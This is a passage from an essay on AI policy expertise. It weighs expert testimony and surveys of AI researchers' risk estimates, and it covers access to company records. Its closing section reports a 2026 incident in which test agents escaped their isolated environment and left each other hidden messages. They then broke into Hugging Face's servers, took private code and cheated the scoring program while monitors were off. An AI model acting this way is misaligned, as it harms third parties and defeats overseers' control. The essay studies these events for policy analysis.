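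Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay in their lane, and raises the question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a good question because an established group could use the boundaries to keep out justified criticism. The reading of Ballantyne is less fair, since Ballantyne suspects that we have to trespass to answer most important questions and distinguishes investigating another field from holding confident opinions about it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. For a policy writer, this means knowing which engineers to take seriously when they say that a rule won't work.

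### Five claims and the people to ask

None of these authors was writing about AI policy, but their accounts help with claims that often come up in it.

| Claim | Whose experience counts most | Why | Who is likely to overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot now in use gives wrong answers in 2% of conversations | Staff who run it and review its answers; customers and claims handlers who meet its mistakes | They see real errors, and an auditor with the records can check the figure | A researcher who has tested it only in a laboratory |
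| A proposed rule would cost little | Operators and compliance staff for the company's costs; economists for the effects on everyone else | The hours of work depend on details inside the company, while many of the benefits fall outside it | A lecturer without figures; an engineer who counts only the company's costs |
| A training method makes models deceptive | Researchers who train models and design tests for deception | They can compare models trained with and without the method | A product engineer who relies on never having noticed deception |
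| AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years | No single group; AI researchers, security specialists, forecasters and political scientists each know part of the answer | It depends on future machines, defences and political decisions | Anyone who gives a confident number from one field |
| A liability rule is workable in law | Lawyers and judges who handle similar cases, with engineers advising on evidence | Courts need a way to establish fault and cause | A developer who knows how the system failed but not how courts assign responsibility |

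Collins and Evans give the example of people who live near a proposed quarry. The residents know better than anyone how it would harm the area, but may know little about its advantages to the wider region. An engineer who has to implement a reporting rule is in a similar position. The engineer's estimate of the extra work may be excellent, but it doesn't include the benefit to customers who avoid harm because another company reported the same fault.

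Judging the claim about deception calls for research experience rather than the industry experience critics usually mention. A model might behave well whenever it detects a test and mislead people at other times. Someone who has run a chatbot for years could easily miss this, while an academic with no industry experience might find it by training two models that differ in only one respect and comparing them. Operators can still help by sending researchers strange conversations to investigate.

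Lawyers and engineers can each help assess the liability rule. Suppose customers can claim compensation only if they prove that a particular fault in the chatbot caused their loss. A lawyer knows what proof a court would accept, and the company's engineer knows whether it still has the version of the model that gave the bad advice. Without that version, the customer may be unable to prove the case.

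Of the five claims, the catastrophe claim depends most on combining expertise from different fields, so Ballantyne would advise working with people from the other fields and being modest about the overall estimate. An AI researcher may have good reasons for a view about what models will be able to do in five years, but needs other people's help to judge whether states would use them in a war. A good record on shorter-term forecasts deserves some weight, though those questions are easier.

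### How much a speaker's word is worth

The odds formula from the previous section shows how much a speaker's reliability matters. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance, which is odds of 3 to 7. A source who is right 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, is 60/40 = 1.5 times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. The source's assertion therefore raises the odds to 4.5 to 7, or about 39%. If the source is right 75% of the time, the ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 9 to 7, or about 56%.

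If experience running AI systems made someone right 75% of the time instead of 60%, it would turn a claim the reader doubts into one that is more likely true than not. But the experience has to improve their accuracy on the claim in question. An engineer may be a better source than a law lecturer on a chatbot's error rate, but a worse one on the liability rule.

Several weaker sources can outweigh a strong one. If three people who are each right 60% of the time reach the same view independently, they raise the reader's estimate from 30% to about 59%. Goldman shows that this depends heavily on their independence. If a second person would repeat the first one's opinion just as readily if it were false, the likelihood ratio for the repetition is 1, and the estimate stays at the 39% it reached after the first opinion. That could happen if ten engineers took their opinion from the same chief scientist,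 or ten academics from the same book. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle Goldman relies on about non-independent opinions is not true in general.

### The wrong experts and the wrong motives

Yampolskiy turns the experience objection against AI developers by calling those who haven't specialised in safety "wrong experts". Collins and Evans would support him this far, because they also treat expertise as limited to a specialism. But his argument works only for claims that safety researchers have studied. A developer may be better qualified than a safety researcher to judge what a reporting rule would cost.

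He thinks developers also have a financial reason to play down risk, because they fear any concession could lead to expensive safety requirements, a moratorium or a ban on their research. He reports that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI led senior researchers to contact its authors with worries about its effect on funding. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that money affects what some researchers want others to say.

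Safety researchers have interests too, since their grants and jobs depend partly on other people believing that the risk is serious. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect. Yampolskiy makes it harder to detect by treating agreement inconsistently. He dismisses the argument that most AI researchers are unworried, on the grounds that voting doesn't determine what is true, yet he defines AI risk sceptics as people who doubt the consensus of the AI safety community.

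Sceptics accuse company staff of exaggerating the danger to promote their products or win favourable rules. Someone who accepts both this charge and Yampolskiy's can dismiss employees' warnings as advertising and their reassurances as attempts to avoid regulation. They can then use the experience objection to dismiss outsiders who give warnings, and Yampolskiy's demand for training in safety to dismiss outsiders who are reassuring. With nobody left to listen to, they keep whatever opinion they started with.

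A motive can be a reason to discount a statement, but it does not make the statement worthless. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of non-profit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, such as companies sponsoring studies of their more promising drugs, but the gap is still a good reason to discount a favourable study that a drug company paid for. An unfavourable one would deserve more attention, because its sponsor had no obvious reason to want that result.

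The same reasoning applies to AI companies. Suppose employees call their company's model safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous, and otherwise give a warning. A reader who starts with a 30% estimate that the model is dangerous should lower it only to about 28% after a reassurance, but raise it to about 46% after a warning, because a warning is twice as likely when the model is dangerous.

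Critics who regard warnings as advertising will reject these figures, and they may be right. But to dismiss both the warnings and the reassurances, they have to claim that employees are no more likely to warn of a danger when it is real than when it isn't. This is a much stronger claim than saying that employees have a motive for what they say, and it needs evidence.

It helps to ask who gains from a statement. Vague talk about a model's enormous power could attract investors, whereas a report that the company's own filter failed in 3% of tests gives customers a reason to leave and regulators something to check. Agreement between people with opposing interests is also useful evidence. If the insurer's engineer and a lawyer for injured customers both say that the company can report serious harm within 24 hours, their employers' interests don't explain why they agree.

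### When readers can check for themselves

Goldman's account helps explain why a speaker's career matters less once readers can examine the reasons behind a claim. A listener has what Goldman calls direct justification when they have good grounds to accept an argument's premises and to think that those premises support its conclusion. The listener then believes the conclusion because of the argument, and doesn't have to infer from the speaker's performance or career that it is probably true.

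Probability theory gives the same result. Let D be the data behind a claim C, and S the speaker's assertion of it. Then

odds of C after D and S = odds before × P(D | C) / P(D | not C) × P(S | D, C) / P(S | D, not C).

If the speaker relies only on D, then once we know D, whether C is true makes no further difference to what the speaker will say. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the assertion adds no evidence about C beyond D.

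Suppose the engineer says that the chatbot gives wrong answers in fewer than 2% of conversations, and the insurer then publishes a random sample of 1,000 conversations, 50 of which contain wrong answers. The sample suggests a rate of about 5%, and so many errors would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were below 2%. The engineer's ten years of experience wouldn't be a good reason to believe the claim despite this evidence. If only ten of the conversations had contained wrong answers, the engineer's salary wouldn't be a reason to reject the claim.

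The speaker's record still matters somewhat because checking is seldom complete. Somebody chose the sample and decided which answers were wrong, and a novice may not notice if they did it badly. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, trying to settle the issue oneself is an extremely unpromising way to choose between experts, because their training gives them a significant advantage. An independent auditor can overcome much of this difficulty for the chatbot's error rate, but not for the chance of catastrophe within ten years, because there is no sample of such decades to inspect.

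## Whether builders and outsiders judge the risk differently

Critics who raise the experience objection often add that the people who build AI aren't worried about it. If this were true, it would help their case, because inexperience might then explain why outsiders are afraid. Surveys can test the claim because it is about what people believe now, not about the future.

MacDonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, answers that "they don't". His main evidence is ten specialists who answered the question on the website Metafact. Eight thought such a threat unlikely or extremely unlikely, one thought it likely and one thought it near certain. Ten volunteers can't tell us much about a whole profession. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true share who think the threat unlikely could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. MacDonald also ranks experts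 by citations, which measure academic standing, so we can't tell from his list who has built anything. One of the eight, the computer scientist Scott Fahlman, wrote that all but two or three of the real AI experts he knew agreed with him, which may well be true but covers only the people he knew.

A fair test would ask the same question of two random samples, one of people who build AI and one of people who don't, and get answers from most of those asked. None of the best-known surveys meets all these conditions, and some don't separate the two groups.

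### A chart from 2014 and a poll from 2016

Yampolskiy's source for the objection about code is a chart that Brian Tomasik drew in 2014 for his website Reducing Suffering. Tomasik had spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft. His chart plots people's years in commercial software against how fast they expected AI to "take off", meaning to advance from human level to far beyond it. A hard takeoff would be too fast for anyone to respond, while a soft one would give society time to adapt and rival projects time to catch up.

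People with long careers in software tended to expect a soft takeoff. Dean Horak, who had 37 years of experience, thought AI would arrive incrementally and merge with human life. Bostrom, who took a hard takeoff seriously as a possibility, had apparently never worked on industry-scale software, and Yudkowsky had about two and a half years of experience. But there were exceptions in both directions. Gates, one of the most experienced people on the chart, thought AI would become extremely powerful very quickly once someone worked out how to build it, while Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, thought a sudden leap was very unlikely.

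Tomasik warned readers not to trust the chart much. He made it in a few hours, and his sample was "not at all random", because he mostly included people whose views he already knew. Many of the figures were guesses. Gates had worked full-time at Microsoft for 33 years, but Tomasik counted only about 20 because much of that work was running a business. He placed Musk among those expecting a hard takeoff partly because Musk seemed so worried. He also doubted that software experience beyond the first few years adds much insight. He left out academic computing mainly because commercial work gave him a more objective measure.

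The chart might also reflect a difference between generations or social circles. Tomasik noted that people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, who were more likely to expect a hard takeoff, were mostly in their twenties and thirties. Their opponents in transhumanist organisations were somewhat older, and older people have had more time to gain software experience. The chart also measures expected takeoff speed rather than danger. Tomasik pointed out that a rogue AI could take off slowly, and he thought that influencing how AI develops might be the most important thing an altruist could do.

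AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a poll of AI experts by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. In March 2016 the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni took this to mean that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

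Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had never asked his respondents about a threat. He had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted everyone who chose that answer, including Russell, as unconcerned. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the results could just as easily have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They preferred a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which Bostrom had used. More than half of its respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad on balance or extremely bad. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his article offered unique data.

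Dafoe and Russell were right about the question, since a person can expect an earthquake in more than 25 years and still want stronger buildings. But their own figure doesn't settle whether builders worry less, because it comes from highly cited researchers, and "bad on balance" includes outcomes far milder than catastrophe. Both polls also predate chatbots based on large language models, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

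### Field's survey of familiarity and concern

A more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), separates industry from academia. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Field asked what they worked on, how well they knew eight technical terms, and how strongly they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

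The comparison involves very few people. Field reports 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff and 9.3% safety researchers, with the rest in other work. Those percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111. That total would mean 57 academics, 14 people from industry and 8 safety researchers. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements.

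| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
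| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Industry staff were a little more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. They were also less likely to think that AGI is too far away to worry about, that we can always turn a badly behaved AI off, or that safety work wastes time. None of these differences means much with 14 people. On the "overstated" question the gap is 0.30, and the standard deviation of all the answers is 1.19, so the standard error of the gap is roughly

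1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/57) ≈ 0.35.

A gap smaller than its standard error could easily be chance. The gap between academics and safety researchers on the same question is 1.70, or about three and a half standard errors. So the clear division in Field's sample is between safety researchers and everyone else. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's project, and people often go into safety work because they are already worried. We also can't learn much about veterans from the survey, because even the most experienced group, the academics, had a median of only about five years in machine learning.

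Field thinks unfamiliarity with safety research may explain much of the scepticism. One of the terms in the survey was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. A system designed to cure a disease and one designed to win at chess would both fail if somebody switched them off. At least 37% of the experts had heard of the term, although the abstract gives the figure as only 21%. Respondents could choose "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" or "know it well". The first two answers together drew 63% and the last two 21%, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The true figure is higher than 37% if anyone chose "heard of it".

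Some respondents must also have accepted much of the idea without knowing the term for it, because just over half agreed that drives such as self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI. Gaps in specialist vocabulary are common among these experts. About two in five had at most heard of Markov random fields, a topic from machine-learning courses. The safety researchers knew this kind of material slightly less well than the others did, which gives some support to critics who suspect that the people most worried about AI know less about ordinary machine learning.

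People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. This correlation doesn't show that reading the literature makes people worried, because worried people have more reason to read it and people who consider the subject science fiction have less.

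The few safety researchers could even have produced the whole correlation by themselves. Suppose that familiarity had no connection with concern among the safety researchers, and none among the other respondents. The correlation across the whole sample would then come entirely from the differences between the safety researchers and the rest:

r = p(1 − p) × (gap in familiarity) × (gap in opinion) / (s₁ × s₂),

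where p is the safety researchers' share of the sample, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of familiarity and opinion. Field's figures imply that p is about 0.09, the gap in opinion is about −1.8 and s₂ is 1.19. If we assume that the safety researchers scored 2.3 points higher on the five-step familiarity scale, and that s₁ was 1.3, then r is about −0.22. This is almost exactly what Field found. Repeating the calculation without the safety researchers would show whether familiarity matters among everybody else.

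Field also ran an experiment that could have tested cause and effect. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, so the experiment could not show what a year of reading might do.

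### Larger surveys and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran much larger surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, and 2,778 replied. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that industry and academic respondents each gave a median of at least 5%. This is better evidence than Field's that people in industry take the risk seriously. But one group's median could have been 5% and the other's 10%, so we can't conclude that the two agreed.

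The same survey gives a reason to doubt that familiarity with the subject explains concern. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. AI Impacts uses the first result to answer the complaint that worried people were keener to take part. It also paid respondents and didn't mention risk in the invitation. But 85% of the people it contacted didn't reply, and we can't know exactly what they would have said.

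AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio summarises it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had risen to 10%, and the average was 18.3%. When the researchers combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

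Portfolio's summary has no separate figures for industry and academia. A bigger problem here is that, according to the summary, the survey probably reached too few people at frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. The survey therefore has the worst coverage of the builders whom critics most want us to trust. Someone who designs recommendation software for an online shop counts as industry too, but may know little about training the largest models.

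The percentages are rough. The median researcher in the 2024 survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but expected the automation of every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, doesn't know why the dates for two events that sound similar are so far apart. It also discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its respondents confused 5% with a tiny number, since anyone who wanted to enter a tiny number could have typed 0 or 1. That is reasonable, but the answers might still depend heavily on the wording, so they can't support fine comparisons between groups.

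A researcher can also take the risk seriously without thinking about it much. In another survey that Portfolio describes, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with the 10% median, just as a homeowner who sees a 10% chance of a flood may still worry more about the mortgage. Respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

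Surveys of AI-risk specialists give more alarming results, but include even fewer builders. Researchers at MIT questioned 272 experts in several rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk each more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Either over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe. The study itself, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only 9 at frontier AI companies. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Their answers are useful for comparing one risk with another, but can't show whether builders are calmer.

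A poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet gives critics some support. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors. But all three work at Chalmers in Gothenburg, so their opinions may not be independent.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI specialists with trained forecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on other subjects. IDM reports that in an earlier tournament by the Institute, the specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, and the forecasters put it much lower. If a lack of technical experience caused alarm, we would expect the opposite. However, the forecasters' lower estimate deserves only modest trust, because both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve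 at mathematics. They expected AI to take until 2030 or later to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in 2025.

The Institute's current Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covers progress as well as risk. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and that the public expected less than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. Company heads see the newest models first, but they also want to impress investors, which gives them a reason to predict fast progress. Even so, this pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that only outsiders believe in rapid progress.

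### What signatures can show

Many people who run AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk of May 2023. They included Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) also lists Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, its co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, as signatories. Their signatures refute the claim that nobody who builds AI gives such warnings, but they don't show how worried the signatories were. The statement contained no probability or specific policy, so someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

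Executives aren't typical of the people who work for them, so a letter from staff is more useful here. AI company employees signed one called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. But the number of signatures is only a minimum for the number of people who agree. If 300 of a company's 3,000 technical staff signed a letter, the share who agree with it could be 10%, if all the others read it and rejected it, or 90%, if most of the others never saw it or feared for their jobs. In September 2026, researchers at AI laboratories and universities published a paper together, which shows that people in both places can agree on a text. But co-authors choose one another, so their agreement is weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

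Self-selection can make a very large difference to survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event at Harvard about the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for a very similar question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The paper attributes the gap partly to worried people being more likely to attend, though the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

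The non-profit Palisade Research has published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety staff are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

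Jacob Coxon is harder to dismiss as a safety specialist. The Hindustan Times described his work as safety research, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* says he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He claims that colleagues privately express fears that executives tone down for the press. He says many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but are caught in a race. This is one former employee's account, but if he is right, a survey that grouped both companies under "industry" would hide a real difference.

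Some very experienced builders still reject the warnings. The Future of Life Institute names Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun as the strongest opponents of the case for existential risk at any major AI company, as of 2025. LeCun thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field. Brooks and Fahlman, who have spent decades in AI, are sceptics too. A reader who defers to builders therefore still has to choose between LeCun's estimate of almost zero and Irving's of about one half.

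## What running AI systems has taught, and who can see the records

LeCun and Irving have both worked for companies that keep detailed records of how their AI systems behave. Academics usually need a company's permission to see such records, and without access they lack the knowledge the records would give them. Critics would be right to blame professors for ignoring evidence that anyone could consult, but when companies keep the evidence to themselves, offering professors access would do more good than complaining about their careers.

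### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked at what both groups write about. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. They searched for words such as "safety" and "bias", then checked the results with an AI model, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They also used an AI model to assign each paper to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit in proportion to its number of authors.

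Companies wrote mostly about alignment and testing, which usually happen before a model's release. When Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the testing papers, only about 15–35% seemed to deal substantively with systems in use. Most of the influential work on ethics and bias came from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight risky topics. The percentages below are shares of each group's total output.

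| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
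| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Together these topics account for about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Companies devote a smaller share of their papers to most of these topics than universities do, but about twice as large a share to invented facts and coding errors, which annoy paying customers.

The search was crude. It counted a paper as medical if the title or abstract mentioned a hospital, a clinician or health insurance, so it missed papers that mentioned only doctors and patients. It also counted a paper about quizzing a model on hospital cases in a laboratory, even if no hospital had ever used the model. The percentages therefore show which subjects people write about, but not how many authors studied a system in use.

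Universities did only slightly better than companies. Strauss and colleagues blame a lack of access, though a critic could say that professors choose laboratory topics because they are easier. Counting papers can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what the academics would have written if they had seen the records. But the companies had access and still published little. In the whole collection, Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, the work that the insurer's engineer does every day. They think companies avoid publishing findings that could put off customers or help someone sue them. Another explanation is that engineers who repair a filter rarely write a paper about it. In either case, outsiders can't read much of what the engineers learned.

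### What the records contain

A log lists events, such as a customer's question and the chatbot's answer, with the time of each. A trace follows one request through the system and shows which documents the chatbot looked up, which other programs it used and the filter's result. Companies also keep safety incident reports, internal test results, the data they used to adjust a model, and figures on how long people stay and whether they come back.

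Suppose a widow asks an insurer's chatbot whether a life policy pays out after a suicide. The log contains her question and the chatbot's refusal. The trace shows that a filter blocked the answer and which version was running. A researcher outside the company can type in the same question and get the same refusal, but can't tell how many customers had this trouble last month.

Without company records, researchers mostly study failures reported in the press, or collections of chats that are old or became public by chance. Anthropic has built a tool called Clio to study conversations without exposing the people in them. Strauss and colleagues point out that it covers people who use Anthropic's own app but leaves out businesses that build products on its models, along with those businesses' customers.

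Strauss and colleagues want companies to share records from high-risk uses through a secure connection. Companies would provide traces, descriptions of each model version, and logs with enough random noise added to hide any individual. Approved academics could take samples up to a limit, accredited auditors could see more if they signed a confidentiality agreement, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The law would protect companies from some lawsuits over what they shared. Similarly, American banks must already report suspicious transactions to the government, but customers can't sue them for reports made in good faith.

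The proposal would let the lecturer from earlier sections find out how often the insurer's filter misfires. Strauss and colleagues expect it to cost companies little, because software for recording traces already exists and uses compatible formats. That seems optimistic, because customers paste entire medical letters into chatbots and someone has to make sure those letters don't reach a university.

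### The dispute over evidence in policy

If companies hold much of the evidence, asking for more before passing a law can mean waiting a long time. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* against several writers who want a high standard of evidence. One is Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. If a chatbot gives a fraudster advice that any search engine would also have found, its marginal risk in that case is close to zero. The test is sensible, because a law aimed at chatbots wouldn't stop that fraud.

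Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors take a milder position in an article that Casper and colleagues also quote. They want policymakers to meet a high standard of evidence when considering "highly committal policy", and they ask for research on the marginal risk of each kind of harm. But they also support incident reporting, monitoring and a registry.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also prefer to study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those flights encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

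Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen suggestions include registering powerful models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They also want companies to monitor their systems after release and report on them regularly. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union fully required this.

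They argue that voluntary reporting isn't enough because written evidence of a danger can be used against a company in court. They quote legal advice that warns firms about engineers who email a supervisor about a possible design fault. An engineer who follows that advice may still know about the fault, but leaves no record for an outside researcher to find.

Casper and colleagues expect critics to call their suggestions too burdensome, and answer that process rules are usually less burdensome than substantive ones and that the largest developers have already promised some of these measures. That answer is convincing for registration, which mostly means filling in a form, but less so for incident reporting. The lecturer's 24-hour rule is a process rule, and with a careless definition of "incident" the regulator would have received thousands of worthless reports a day. Someone with operational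 experience has to help write such rules, even if everyone agrees on their purpose.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Bommasani and his co-authors also want incident reports. The disagreement with Casado is harder to resolve. Measuring marginal risk requires comparing the harm people do with AI to the harm they would have done without it. Companies hold many of the records that would help measure the harm done with AI, so anyone who makes this comparison a condition for new rules should explain how researchers will get those records. Casper and colleagues also complain, fairly, that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors didn't disclose their ties to AI businesses.

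### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, companies' own reports gave outsiders an unusual chance to see how people with operational experience had used it. In July, while taking a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI described what happened in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report.

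OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran it on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and left out safeguards that protect its customers to see what the models could do without them. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

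The agents were meant to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this was unnecessary, because most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating and OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't check how they had got it. Their written reasoning shows that they expected it to check.

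Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual use of login credentials inside the company. Staff stopped the test and began to investigate. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July.

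OpenAI had AI monitors that read another model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it wasn't running them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it afterwards, when it knew what to look for. AI helped with the investigation because there were far too many records for people to read. OpenAI's summary covers its own detection of the agents, so it doesn't show whether Hugging Face's staff used AI to find them.

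OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of an internal server. It repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its security tests on 7 July. It says the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

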